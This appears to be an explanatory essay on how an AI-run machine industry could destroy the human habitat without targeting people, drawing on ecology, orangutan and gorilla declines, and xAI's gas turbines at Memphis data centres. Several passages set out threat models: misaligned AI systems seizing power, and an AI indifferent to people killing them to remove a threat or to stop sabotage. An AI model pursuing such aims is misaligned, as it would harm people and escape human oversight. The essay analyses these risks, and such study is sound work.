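# How Machine Industry Could Destroy the Human Habitat Without Competing with Humans

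## How one group can exclude another without competing with it

An ape that lives on wild fruit can lose its food to monkeys that strip the fig trees first, or to a farmer who cuts the trees down to plant maize. Only the monkeys compete with the ape for food. The farmer has no use for figs and may never see an ape, but clearing the trees does more lasting harm, because trees stripped by monkeys will fruit again.

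Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that humans could lose their habitat in the second way. They have in mind an advanced machine industry, meaning mines, factories, power plants and computers that AI systems and robots run, maintain and extend without human labour. Such an industry would not consume human food or take human jobs for their own sake, but it could still change the land, air, temperature and sunlight that people need and machines do not. It would then exclude people without competing with them, because it would remove the conditions they live on without using the same food or performing the same role.

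### Competition, amensalism and lost habitat

In ecology, the competitive exclusion principle states that two species limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. The biologist Garrett Hardin summarized it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) and listed its conditions: the two populations do not interbreed, they do the same thing in the same territory, and one multiplies at least slightly faster than the other.

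Hardin illustrated the principle with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their joint balance reaches two million dollars, the bank takes one million away, from each in proportion to their holdings. This leaves the ratio between the accounts unchanged, but the interest shifts it by a factor of 1.0201/1.02 every year. If the accounts start equal, the faster-growing one is a thousand times larger after about 70,000 years, and the other eventually holds nothing. The limit on the joint balance represents the finite food and shelter in any real environment.

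The standard laboratory example comes from Georgii Gause, who grew two species of the single-celled organism *Paramecium* in the 1930s. According to Macmillan's *Community Ecology*, each species reached a large population when Gause grew it alone. When he grew them together, *P. aurelia* continued to do well and *P. caudatum* declined to extinction. The separate cultures show that *P. caudatum* would have thrived in the dish without its rival. A forest cleared for maize is different, because an ape could not live in the field even if the farmer were gone.

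Amensalism is an ecological relation in which one species harms another without being helped or harmed itself. A Macmillan biology textbook gives the example of elephants, which crush insects as they walk through a forest and are unaffected by doing so. The textbook adds that amensal relations tend to be more accidental than other kinds, and that real cases can be hard to classify.

*Asymmetrical Interactions between Ungulates and Phytophagous Insects* (Gomez and Gonzalez-Megias 2002) reports a three-year field experiment in Spain that controlled which animals could reach a shrub eaten by sheep, ibex and a leaf beetle. Beetle numbers rose where the sheep and ibex were absent, but the beetles had no effect on the sheep and ibex. Weevils on the same shrubs increased even more, with over four times as many emerging per shrub when the large animals were kept out. The large animals had been harming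 the weevils partly by eating their food and partly by swallowing them along with it. Gomez and Gonzalez-Megias concluded that such unequal interactions are sometimes closer to amensalism or predation than to pure competition.

Farming does not fit the definition of amensalism exactly either, because the farmer gains from the clearing, though not from the disappearance of the apes. Ecologists also count space among the things that species compete for, so ape and farmer are competitors in that broad sense. The important difference is that a slightly faster-growing *P. caudatum* might have won in Gause's dish, while an ape twice as good at finding fruit would survive no longer in a maize field.

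A model by Tilman, May, Lehman and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, makes the point more sharply: as habitat disappears, the best competitors die out first. The arithmetic behind models of this kind is short. Picture a landscape of patches, and let *p* be the share that a species occupies, *c* the rate at which it colonises empty patches, *m* the rate at which its local populations die out, and *D* the share of patches that someone has destroyed. Then

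dp/dt = c·p·(1 − D − p) − m·p,

which settles at p = 1 − D − m/c. If m/c is 0.6, the species occupies 40% of an intact landscape. It dies out once 40% of the patches are gone, although the other 60% still stand. Strong competitors in these models are slow colonisers (this is what leaves room for weaker species), so their m/c is high and they reach the threshold early. The loss also comes late. Tilman and colleagues call it a debt, because the extinctions follow generations after the destruction that caused them.

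One group can exclude another without taking its land, by making the conditions there unsuitable. Tilman and Lehman (2001), in *Human-caused environmental change*, warned that within 50 to 100 years the combination of conditions in a region, including its climate and soil chemistry, may fall outside the range in which many of its plants evolved. They thought that such changes might come to cause more extinctions worldwide than direct habitat destruction does.

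*The Current Status of the World's Primates* lists agriculture, hunting and logging as the main threats to apes and other primates. Farming can also create competition that did not exist before. *Savanna chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) crop feeding at Dindefelo, Senegal* reports that chimpanzees in several West African countries feed on crops, so they and the farmers want the same food.

### The argument about machine industry, step by step

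The general form of the argument appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. It calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the whole Earth in ways humans could neither stop nor reverse.

1. Machine industry grows, because it can use its output to build more of itself.
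2. It needs energy, matter and space. It does not need breathable air, mild temperatures, clean water or living ecosystems.
3. Its by-products, and the sheer room it takes up, alter these conditions across the Earth.
4. Nothing in the aims of the AI systems that run it makes it stop, and humans are no longer able to stop it.
5. Humans die, although no one has targeted them.

The argument is strong largely because people need many conditions to hold at once in order to live. *ARCHES* lists oxygen, liquid water, the absence of poisons, radiation levels, air pressure, temperature and digestible food. Industry may be unlikely to break any particular condition, but the chance that it breaks at least one is much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten such conditions and that unrestrained industry has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one. The chance that all ten hold is then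 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of catastrophe.

That figure depends heavily on the ten conditions being independent. If one act of carelessness would break all ten and ordinary care would protect all ten, the risk falls back to 5%. A similar doubt applies to the comparison in *ARCHES* with a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly kill an unprotected human. People design and test AI systems rather than picking them at random, and *ARCHES* itself treats the risk as depending on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. It cites Charles Perrow's theory that tightly coupled, complex systems should be expected to fail, but also studies of organisations that ran hazardous systems for decades without incident.

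The most discussed way humans might lose the ability to stop the industry's expansion is an AI takeover. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, gain effectively all power over the world. A review in Lawfare (2025) pointed out that whether such systems could overthrow humanity is unsettled. The steps above do not strictly require a takeover, though. Companies and governments that each gain by expanding, and lose by pausing alone, could make the industry much larger while humans remain nominally in charge.

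Each premise can be checked against a real or proposed case. The loss of orangutan and gorilla forests to farms tests whether intelligent animals are excluded on a large scale without competition or intent. Gas turbines and cooling systems at today's AI data centres test whether the by-products of computing already reach the air and water of people nearby. The AI researcher Andrew Critch's scenarios of machines taking over farmland test whether industry would claim the land that feeds people. Oxygen is the hardest test of the claim that machines can do without a human atmosphere, since some machines need it to burn fuel, though it corrodes many others. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as waste heat, which tests whether growth could make the Earth too hot even if the industry emitted no pollution. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing most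 of its light, would test whether people could lose their habitat to machines that never touch the Earth. Physics alone will not settle the premise that nothing makes the industry stop, because that depends on costs and motives.

### Indifference, hostility and the removal of a threat

In this argument, indifference means giving no weight to whether humans live, which is different from wanting them dead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) opens by calling "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. He said "we tend to die as a side effect" if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

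An AI that is indifferent to people might also kill them deliberately. Soares argues in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that it might do so because humans who have built one powerful AI could build another, which might endanger the first. Similarly, a farmer who clears a forest with no concern for the chimpanzees in it may later shoot one to stop it raiding his maize, still without malice. Soares also suggests that an AI could burn the living world as fuel, which in ecological terms is closer to predation than to amensalism.

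These motives call for different remedies. Even a slight reason to spare people could be enough to overcome pure indifference, provided that sparing them takes few resources. That condition would not protect people from a hostile AI, because it would give up resources to harm them. If an AI wants to remove a threat, the outcome depends on how dangerous people seem and whether guarding them takes fewer resources than killing them. Evidence about heat, air or sunlight is relevant only to unintended deaths.

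### What people need and what machines need

The claim that machines can operate where humans cannot is well supported for individual machines. They already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars, which people can visit only inside other machines. The claim is much less well supported for a whole industry. Mars rovers are built in factories on Earth, where people still work and breathe the air. The comparison below covers machines as they are now.

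| Condition | Humans | Present machines | Where the needs overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A body core near 37 °C, and surroundings that let the body lose heat | Processors run hotter than a living body can, but must shed heat all the time | Hot surroundings make cooling harder for both |
| Oxygen | About a fifth of the air at sea level; death within minutes without it | None for electric motors and processors; engines and gas turbines burn it | Any industry that burns fuel in air |
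| Humidity | A wide range, but damp heat stops sweat from cooling the body | A moderate range: damp corrodes circuits, and very dry air encourages static discharge | Both do badly in hot, wet air |
| Water | A few litres of clean water a day to drink, and far more to grow food | Often large amounts for cooling, and very pure water for making chips; some designs use little | Fresh water |
| Food | Digestible plants and animals, and so soil, rain and sunlight | Electricity, spare parts and refined materials | Land and sunlight, which can feed crops or solar panels |
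| Toxins | Low tolerance of many gases, metals and organic compounds | No metabolism to poison, but dust, salt and corrosive gases do damage | Corrosive gases, which harm lungs and circuits alike |

The last column gives some reason for caution about the second step of the argument. Computers need cooling and clean surroundings, so an industry that filled the air with hot, corrosive fumes would make its own equipment fail. But this may not protect people much, because a data centre can filter, dry and chill the air inside its own walls and push the heat outside, leaving the surrounding countryside no better off. People can live in sealed buildings too, but eight billion of them would need farms inside, and someone would have to build and supply the buildings.

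### Three questions that people often run together

People debating this argument tend to switch between three questions. The first is whether unrestrained growth of machine industry would ruin the human habitat. The answer depends mostly on physics, chemistry and growth rates, and requires no knowledge of the minds of AI systems.

It also matters what share of its eventual resources a machine industry would give up by slowing, moving or cleaning its operations so that humans can live on Earth. That share could be small even for an industry that would otherwise make Earth uninhabitable. For instance, if the worst damage came from the last few doublings of industry on the Earth's surface, the industry could make those doublings somewhere else and lose little besides time.

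The remaining question is whether anyone with the power to restrain the industry would make the sacrifice needed to do so. The size of the sacrifice does not settle this. A builder could often spare an ants' nest by moving a driveway one metre, but most builders never find out that the nest is there. People also give up a great deal for things they value. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, separated the three questions in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, and he disagrees with Soares mostly about the last. He accepts that industry growing as fast as it can would wreck the human habitat, but doubts that AI systems would care so little about people as to let it happen.

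## Orangutans, gorillas and the farms that replaced their forests

People's treatment of the other great apes is the closest thing to a historical test of this argument. Rollo draws the parallel in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* and warns that a superintelligent AI's demand for materials and energy "could push us to the margins". Borneo's orangutans are a good case for checking the argument because researchers have counted their nests, mapped their forest from satellites, asked villagers how many they kill and added up what conservation has cost.

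The evidence only partly fits the parallel. People cleared the forest for farms without any ill will towards the apes, but in the best-studied period most of the lost orangutans disappeared from forest that was still standing, most likely because people killed them.

### Why companies cleared the lowlands

Bornean orangutans live in lowland forest, rarely above 500 metres. *Pongo pygmaeus (Bornean Orangutan)* (Ancrenaz, Gumal and colleagues, 2016), an assessment for the international Red List of threatened species, estimates that suitable habitat covered about 255,000 km² in the 1950s, roughly a third of the island. Oil palm also grows well on low, warm, wet land. Its fruit yields a cheap oil used in cooking, processed food, soap and fuel. A company that clears forest to plant it can often sell the timber first.

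*Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest* reports that oil palm, which is especially extensive, and other crops such as rubber, timber and pulpwood have replaced forest in the region. Borneo, Sumatra and Peninsular Malaysia together lost roughly 11% of their lowland forest and 20% of their peat swamp forest between 2000 and 2010. From 1973 to 2010, Borneo lost 39% of its rainforest, including almost 99,000 km² of prime orangutan habitat, according to *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times*.

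Clearing the forests did not require anyone to have an opinion about orangutans. Governments on Borneo issue concessions, which are permits to use an area for logging or plantations, and apes live in many of these areas. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* reports that 78% of the orangutans' range is outside protected areas and 19% is inside oil palm concessions. If companies used every plantation permit, and people also cleared the unprotected land that no permit covers, orangutans would lose 49% of their range.

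Loggers have done less harm than planters because a logger can take some trees and leave the rest of the apes' habitat standing, whereas an oil palm planter replaces it. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* reports that most forest loss happened inside plantation concessions and comparatively little inside logging concessions. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* reports that more than three quarters of Borneo's wild orangutans live in forests that companies exploit for timber, and that they can survive there if the logging is light.

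Orangutans feed in the canopy and sleep in nests they build from branches, so clearing the forest removes both their food and their sleeping places. They also reproduce too slowly to make up for many extra deaths. Females give birth only once every six to nine years, according to Down To Earth's *Climate-fuelled landslides may have killed 58 of world's rarest great apes*. At that rate, a hundred adult females bear about 13 infants a year. About half are female, and they must survive for more than a decade before they breed.

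### Counting nests from 1999 to 2015

Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018), in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*, combined field surveys, a statistical model and satellite maps to estimate how many of the apes disappeared over sixteen years. People seldom see wild orangutans, so surveyors walk or fly along a straight line and count nests. The standard conversion from nests to animals is

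density = N / (L × 2w × p × r × t),

where *N* is the number of nests seen, *L* the length of the line, *w* the distance on each side within which the surveyor reliably sees nests, *p* the share of animals that build nests, *r* the number each builds per day, and *t* the number of days a nest stays visible. Take ten nests in one kilometre and, for illustration, a *w* of 15 metres, a *p* of 0.9, an *r* of 1 and a *t* of 300 days. The result is about 1.2 orangutans per km².

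Voigt and colleagues pooled surveys from across the species' range, which recorded 36,555 nests along 4,316 km of ground and helicopter lines. Surveyors found 22.5 nests per kilometre at the start of the period and 10.1 at the end. The researchers then modelled how density varied with climate, forest type and human population, and used the model to estimate density in places nobody had surveyed. They estimated a loss of 148,500 orangutans, with a 95% confidence interval of 48,100 to 252,300. That interval is very wide, and its lower end is well below the "more than 100,000" in the paper's title.

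The least reliable number in the conversion is *t*, the time a nest lasts, because it varies between sites. If nests had rotted twice as fast in 2015 as in 1999, surveyors would have found half as many nests even if no apes had died. Voigt and colleagues compiled lifespan records for more than a thousand nests and found no sign of such a change.

To look for causes, researchers compared their estimates of orangutan losses with maps of land use. Orangutans declined fastest, by 63% to 75%, where people had cleared the forest or turned it into industrial plantations, but only about 14,000 of the lost animals, or 9%, had lived there. The decline was slower in primary and selectively logged forest, at 49% to 56%, but these forests held far more orangutans and lost about 100,000 of them, two thirds of the total. The rest were lost from regrowth, older plantations and other land.

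In the model, recent deforestation near a survey line was unexpectedly associated with slightly more orangutans, although the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Voigt and colleagues suggest that apes displaced by clearing may crowd into the adjacent forest for a while, and that a flexible diet may let them survive for some years before their numbers fall. If so, some of the deaths that clearing causes happen later and elsewhere, much like the extinction debt in Tilman's model of destroyed habitat.

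### How displaced apes become targets

Voigt and colleagues thought killing was the most plausible explanation for the orangutan losses in standing forest, partly because nobody had reported an epidemic like those that have swept through African apes. Interview surveys from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, also suggested that people there killed an average of 2,256 orangutans a year. Orangutans breed so slowly that losing about 1% of breeding females a year is enough to drive a population to extinction. Serge Wich, who helped lead the study, told Science News that killing was "likely the number one threat" (*In Borneo, hunting emerges as a key threat to endangered orangutans*).

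That is an uncertain inference. At 2,256 a year, killings would total about 36,000 over sixteen years, while the central estimate of the loss in Kalimantan's standing forests is 93,000. The lower end of that estimate is 26,500, so the figures are compatible, but they agree only if the true loss was well below the central estimate, villagers under-reported an illegal act, or much of the gap consists of infants the dead females would have borne. Estimated hunting pressure also had no detectable effect on orangutan density in Voigt and colleagues' model, though human population density did, which may reflect hunting.

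Evidence from Sarawak and Sumatra strengthens the case that killing contributes to orangutan declines. In Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo, clearing and plantations affected only 0.4% of the area where orangutans live, yet numbers in the state's forests fell by roughly half (though the populations there are small and the estimates rough). Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026) reports that the decline took place between 2011 and 2023 and that habitat loss alone cannot explain it. The researchers also pointed to killing, conflict and the breaking up of forest. According to the underlying study, *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* (2026), 82% of the animals live inside protected areas, but legal protection keeps out few hunters without patrols.

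People kill orangutans for food, in conflicts with farmers and for the pet trade, in which hunters often shoot a mother to take her infant, according to PBS's *Nearly 150,000 Bornean orangutans disappeared since 1999, halving population*. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* reports that about half of the animals killed are eaten. The killing also predates the plantations. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* proposes that hunters had already reduced orangutan numbers as people moved into Borneo's swamp forests from the nineteenth century onwards. It cites genetic evidence that orangutans in the Malaysian state of Sabah declined at least tenfold within the last century or two.

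Even so, clearing and killing are connected. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* cites studies from Kalimantan in which conflict killings were more frequent closer to land newly converted to industrial farming. Hunting for meat also tended to rise as the forest around a village shrank. When a company clears forest, the surviving orangutans may move into what remains beside it. If fruit there runs short, they may eat young palms or a villager's orchard, and the villager may shoot them. Voigt's analysis would count an ape killed this way a kilometre inside the trees as a loss from standing forest. The 9% is therefore best read as a minimum for the effect of farming.

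Fire can strand apes on plantations within days. In September 2026, rescuers in West Kalimantan collected six orangutans, two of them nursing infants, from plantations where they were stuck after flames cut them off from their forest (The Standard, *Indonesia rescues six orangutans from fires in a week*).

Only part of this applies to machines and people. A machine industry would have no reason to eat humans or sell their children as pets, so if most orangutans died for those reasons, most of the decline is closer to predation than to exclusion without competition. Conflict over crops is a closer parallel. People who had lost their farmland to machines would take power, water and materials from the installations, and perhaps try to wreck them, so even an industry indifferent to people would have a reason to remove them.

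Orangutan numbers can recover after hunting stops if the forest is still there. The Star's *Orangutan population improving at Sungai Menyang Special Conservation Area, says WWF-Malaysia* (2026) reports a rise from 115 to 167 animals in about a decade at one site in Sarawak. DayakDaily's *Wild orangutan population in Ulu Sungai Menyang, Batang Ai, shows significant rise* links the rise to ranger schemes, help with local livelihoods and tourism. Growth of nearly 4% a year is fast for an animal with such long gaps between births, so arrivals from nearby forest or better counting may explain some of it. Numbers can't recover like this on a palm plantation, however well its owner behaves. So although hunting may have killed more orangutans between 1999 and 2015, clearing does more to limit how many can live on the island in the future.

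### How many are left, and what burned in 2026

Estimates of the surviving Bornean orangutan population differ widely. Down To Earth's *Wildfires ravage 60% of Bornean orangutan habitat in Kalimantan, warns conservation group* (2026) gives about 57,350, against 288,500 in 1973. Sarawak Tribune's *Conservationists step up efforts to protect the orangutan* gives 71,000. Erik Meijaard, another of Voigt's co-authors, put the range of estimates at 75,000 to 100,000 in the Taipei Times (2018), and explained that nobody knew how many orangutans were living in plantations and burned forest. The differences between these sources' estimates reflect methods more than changes in the number of orangutans, though everyone agrees that the number is falling.

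Sumatra has far fewer orangutans than Borneo. Orangutan Republik's *New Study Reveals a Troubling Decline in Sumatra's Orangutans* (2026) reports 11,694 Sumatran orangutans and 716 of a third species, the Tapanuli orangutan. In November 2025 a cyclone set off tens of thousands of landslides in the Tapanuli orangutans' main forest and killed an estimated 58 of them, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). That is about 8% of the species. If greenhouse gases made the rain heavier, as Down To Earth's term "climate-fuelled" implies, those deaths are a purer example of unintended harm than anything on Borneo, because the people who burned the fuel had never been near the forest and wanted nothing from it.

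In late September 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) warned that fires were burning in habitats that hold 52% of Borneo's orangutans, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia fires threaten critically endangered orang utan*. The Indonesian government counted just over 202,000 hectares burned nationwide from January to July. Nusantara Atlas, an independent mapping project, put the total for January to August at nearly 900,000 hectares.

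The 60% in Down To Earth's headline is the share of the affected area that lay in orangutan habitat, not the share of habitat affected. Geopix, the campaign group that produced the figure, counted 42.8 million hectares as affected, nearly fifty times the larger estimate of burned land. Its hotspot count is easier to interpret. Of the 22,744 hotspots it found in Kalimantan between June and August, 17,865 were inside orangutan habitat. In October, *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* (Hanung, 2026) described the Bornean apes as choking on haze while businesses pushed further into the Tapanuli forests.

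### A billion dollars for orangutans

Governments, charities, companies and communities spent $870 million on protecting orangutans in Kalimantan, Sabah and Sumatra from 2000 to 2019, or $1.16 billion after adjusting for inflation, according to *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans* (Santika, Sherman and colleagues, 2022). Annual spending rose from an average of $26 million at the start of the period to $67 million at the end.

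Over the same two decades, the average probability of finding orangutans in a given part of their range fell by about 20%. The table expresses this decline as the number of orangutans per 5 by 5 km square.

| Region | Yearly spending per km² of habitat | Orangutans per 25 km², 2000 to 2019 | Activity with the highest return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimantan | $85 | 17.4 to 13.8 | Protecting habitat |
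| Sabah | $676 | 13.9 to 11.4 | Public outreach |
| Sumatra | $272 | 10.3 to 8.7 | Patrolling |

Sabah spent eight times as much per km² on conservation as Kalimantan and lost orangutans almost as fast. Cardiff University's *One billion dollars not enough to halt orangutan decline* reports that the spending did not stop the decline, though the decline might have been steeper without it. Santika and colleagues estimated the effect of each conservation activity by comparing the modelled chance of finding orangutans in each square with the chance if nobody had carried out that activity. In Sumatra, protecting habitat raised the chance by 16% in each five-year period, and patrolling raised it by 12%.

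Protecting orangutans looks cheap. In Kalimantan, each $10,000 a year spent on protecting habitat was associated with 7.4 more orangutans per square, or about $1,350 a year for each additional ape. For patrolling in Sumatra, the figure is about $4,300. Moving orangutans from danger to another forest is less cost-effective because it is expensive and many of the animals die. These figures come from a model that estimates an activity's effect mainly from distance to the project. Santika and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some spending and that it is hard to reconstruct what would have happened without conservation. The figures show which methods work better, but they are a shaky basis for predicting what another billion dollars would achieve.

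The world could have afforded to do more. The $67 million a year spent on orangutan conservation was less than one millionth of world output. Borneo had roughly 155,000 km² of suitable habitat left around 2010, and patrolling all of it at the $1,303 per km² that Sabah spends would cost about $200 million a year. That is three times the total being spent on orangutans, but still a tiny share of world output.

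These sums leave out most of the cost of sparing a forest, which is the profit given up by not growing palm oil there. Sabah's government paid little for the land when it turned state forest into reserves, so the lost harvest appears in no conservation budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a plantation makes a profit of $500 per hectare a year. A square kilometre would then earn its owner $50,000 a year, hundreds of times what was spent on conservation in the same area of Kalimantan. Leaving all the oil palm concessions in the orangutans' range unplanted (19% of 155,000 km²) would cost about $1.5 billion a year. That is only about $15 of every $1 million the world economy produces, but it is nearly the whole value of the land to the companies and districts that hold the permits. The decision lay with people for whom sparing the orangutans was expensive, so nobody had to weigh the orangutans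 against the world economy.

### Mountain gorillas and their guards

Mountain gorillas have done much better on much less land. The world's population, slightly over 1,000 animals, lives in two forests of 455 and 329 km² in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas*. Together the forests are about the size of New York City, and dense farming populations surround both. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* reports that gorilla numbers in the larger forest, the Virunga massif, fell drastically in the 1970s, levelled off in the 1980s and have grown steadily since.

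*Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla* credits the growth to several measures working together. Guards patrol the forest against illegal activity. Staff get some gorilla groups used to people, so that researchers can follow their health and veterinarians can treat sick or injured animals in the forest. This also makes tourism possible. Visitors pay to spend time near the gorillas, and the yearly income from each living group gives governments and neighbouring villages a reason to want it alive, even if they feel no affection for the animals. Because the measures were combined, it is hard to tell how much the income contributed and how much the guards and vets did. The term "extreme conservation", from Robbins, Gray and colleagues' *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (2011), is fair, since few wild animals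 receive veterinary care.

The gorillas are still confined to the forest that people left them, with farms on every side. According to *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas*, the growing population has little room to spread and is approaching the number that its forest can support. In some areas, groups now meet up to six times as often as before, and these encounters can kill males or infants. The gorillas can no longer escape crowding by moving, as they once might have.

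### Two readings of the ape precedent

People who expect AI systems to leave some humans alive can cite the great apes as support. Humans have long had the power to exterminate these apes but have not done so. They even pay rangers and vets to keep them alive, although most people rarely think about orangutans. If such weak concern is enough for a rich species to save another from extinction, a machine industry much richer than ours might save humanity with even less concern.

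On the other reading, concern for apes became effective after the most useful land had gone, and it mostly saved what remained, even though saving more would have cost the world very little. In Sabah, most of the deforestation took place before 2000. The state then raised its protected areas from 12% of its land to nearly 30%, and by 2020 more than 70% of its orangutans lived inside them. In the floodplain of Sabah's Kinabatangan river, people had destroyed more than 80% of the original forest by the time *The Costs of Exclusion* described a project there to help villagers and apes live side by side. The gorillas' recovery also began after farms had surrounded them.

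Both readings describe the past accurately, but the second is a more useful guide to the effects of a weak preference, which protects a species far better than it protects individuals or their land. That would be little comfort if the species were our own, since a decline as steep as the Bornean orangutan's since 1973 would leave about 1.6 billion people alive out of eight billion. The record also doesn't show that people will pay to spare a species when the price is low. The price of sparing orangutans was low for decades, but logging and planting continued.

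Apes have also been luckier than humans could count on being in two ways. The first is that people need a living biosphere themselves. The 2026 fires that endangered orangutans also sent suffocating haze over Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, so governments have reasons unrelated to apes to prevent more fires. Santika and colleagues point out that standing forest also limits floods and soil erosion and keeps the air cleaner for nearby villages. Orangutans get some protection because they need the same air as people and some of the same trees. Machines that needed neither would have no such reason to preserve them, so humans would not have this protection.

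The second is that some humans like apes. They see something of themselves in gorillas and will travel across the world to be near them. This fondness did not have to be widespread to have an effect. *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates* reports that two donors alone, the Arcus Foundation and the United States Fish and Wildlife Service, gave about $18 million for ape conservation and research in the 2019 fiscal year. But the people who cared also needed their own money, laws that let them buy or guard land, and governments that would listen to them. Whether AI systems would care about people even that much is a separate question. If a few did, inside an otherwise indifferent machine industry, they could do as much for humans only if they had similar freedom to act.

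## Gas turbines and cooling at today's AI data centres

Electricity grids cannot always supply a large new data centre immediately, so some AI companies generate power nearby by burning gas. The best-documented example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI. Its gas turbines in and around Memphis, Tennessee, are a small test of whether a company in a hurry protects its neighbours' air when doing so is cheap. Because people run xAI, the case is evidence of how cost and delay affect industrial decisions, but it cannot show how an industry run by AI systems would behave.

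### Turbines first, permits later

By August 2024 xAI was running turbines at Colossus, its first Memphis data centre, without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which enforces federal air law there, did not require one for temporary turbines, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). Local groups objected that month in a letter to the county, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), pointing out that Memphis had exceeded the federal limit for ozone, the main gas in smog, three years in a row.

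xAI eventually had 35 turbines on the site. *How come I can't breathe?* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that none had pollution controls and that the area already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma. xAI's consultant argued that a temporary source may run for up to 364 days without a permit, a defence that the software developer Simon Willison highlighted on his blog. The company applied for permits that winter, about six months after the turbines started. In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines, which were to have catalytic controls, according to the Tri-State Defender. xAI removed the other 20.

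A month later xAI began installing turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. There were 27 by December, according to a complaint that the civil rights organisation NAACP later filed, and 69 by the following July. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that the turbines were mobile, and therefore exempt from permits, because they sat on trailers. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines need permits if they could emit enough pollution. Drone images showed the turbines still running afterwards (Simon 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*).

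Residents complained of noise as well as fumes. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* quotes one resident saying of Musk, "I can't do anything about it, because he's got more money than me." The NAACP sued in April 2026. In June the Justice Department asked the court to end the case, calling the data centre a matter of "paramount national security".

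In October, Judge Debra Brown refused the Trump administration's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop running the turbines. The state regulator replied that the ruling does not bind it, and it has given some of the turbines five extra months. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

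### How a turbine makes nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides inflame the lungs and help to form ozone. Natural gas contains very little nitrogen, so nearly all the nitrogen in these pollutants comes from the air that the turbine draws in. The two atoms of a nitrogen molecule hold together so tightly that a moderate flame barely affects them. Above about 1,500 °C, stray oxygen atoms start to pull them apart:

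O + N₂ → NO + N

N + O₂ → NO + O

The second reaction frees another oxygen atom, which can react with another nitrogen molecule, so the two reactions repeat for as long as the gas stays hot. The first reaction is the slower one, and its rate constant is roughly proportional to exp(−38,000/*T*), where *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Heating a flame from 1,800 to 2,000 K therefore makes this reaction about eight times faster. Engineers mix extra air into the fuel before it burns to keep the flame cooler.

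Selective catalytic reduction removes much of what still forms. The equipment sprays ammonia into the exhaust, and the mixture flows over a catalyst at a few hundred degrees:

4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O

The reaction leaves nitrogen and water vapour, though some ammonia escapes unused. According to the figures Willison quotes, the controls would cut nitrogen oxides from xAI's first turbines by 78%, from 9 parts per million to 2. Removing carbon monoxide and formaldehyde requires a different catalyst, and neither catalyst removes carbon dioxide.

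Reuters used manufacturers' data for 30 of the Southaven turbines to estimate that running them all year at 80% of capacity would emit nearly 2,500 US tons of nitrogen oxides, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde. Emitting 100 tons of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxide is enough to require a federal permit. For 59 turbines, the Nashville radio station WPLN reports about 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides based on xAI's own data, or 5,300 according to an outside analyst. Tennessee's largest coal plant emits 3,921 tons. The comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI because the coal plant's figure is for a real year while the turbines' figures assume constant running, but the coal plant also has much more generating capacity. A 78% cut would reduce the 4,400 tons to about 1,000.

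### Air measurements near the turbines

Emission totals don't measure how much pollution people breathe, because hot exhaust rises and wind dilutes it. xAI's defenders can cite work by University of Memphis researchers, described in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. The researchers entered xAI's reported emissions into a computer model of how pollutants spread, which predicted a rise of about 1% in fine particles in two neighbourhoods near the first site. Satellite data showed no significant change in those particles after the data centre opened, and a laboratory's two-day test in June 2025 also agreed with the model.

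That was probably the test that the City of Memphis published, which found no dangerous levels of ten pollutants. Critics said the test had left out a key pollutant (De Chant 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions*).

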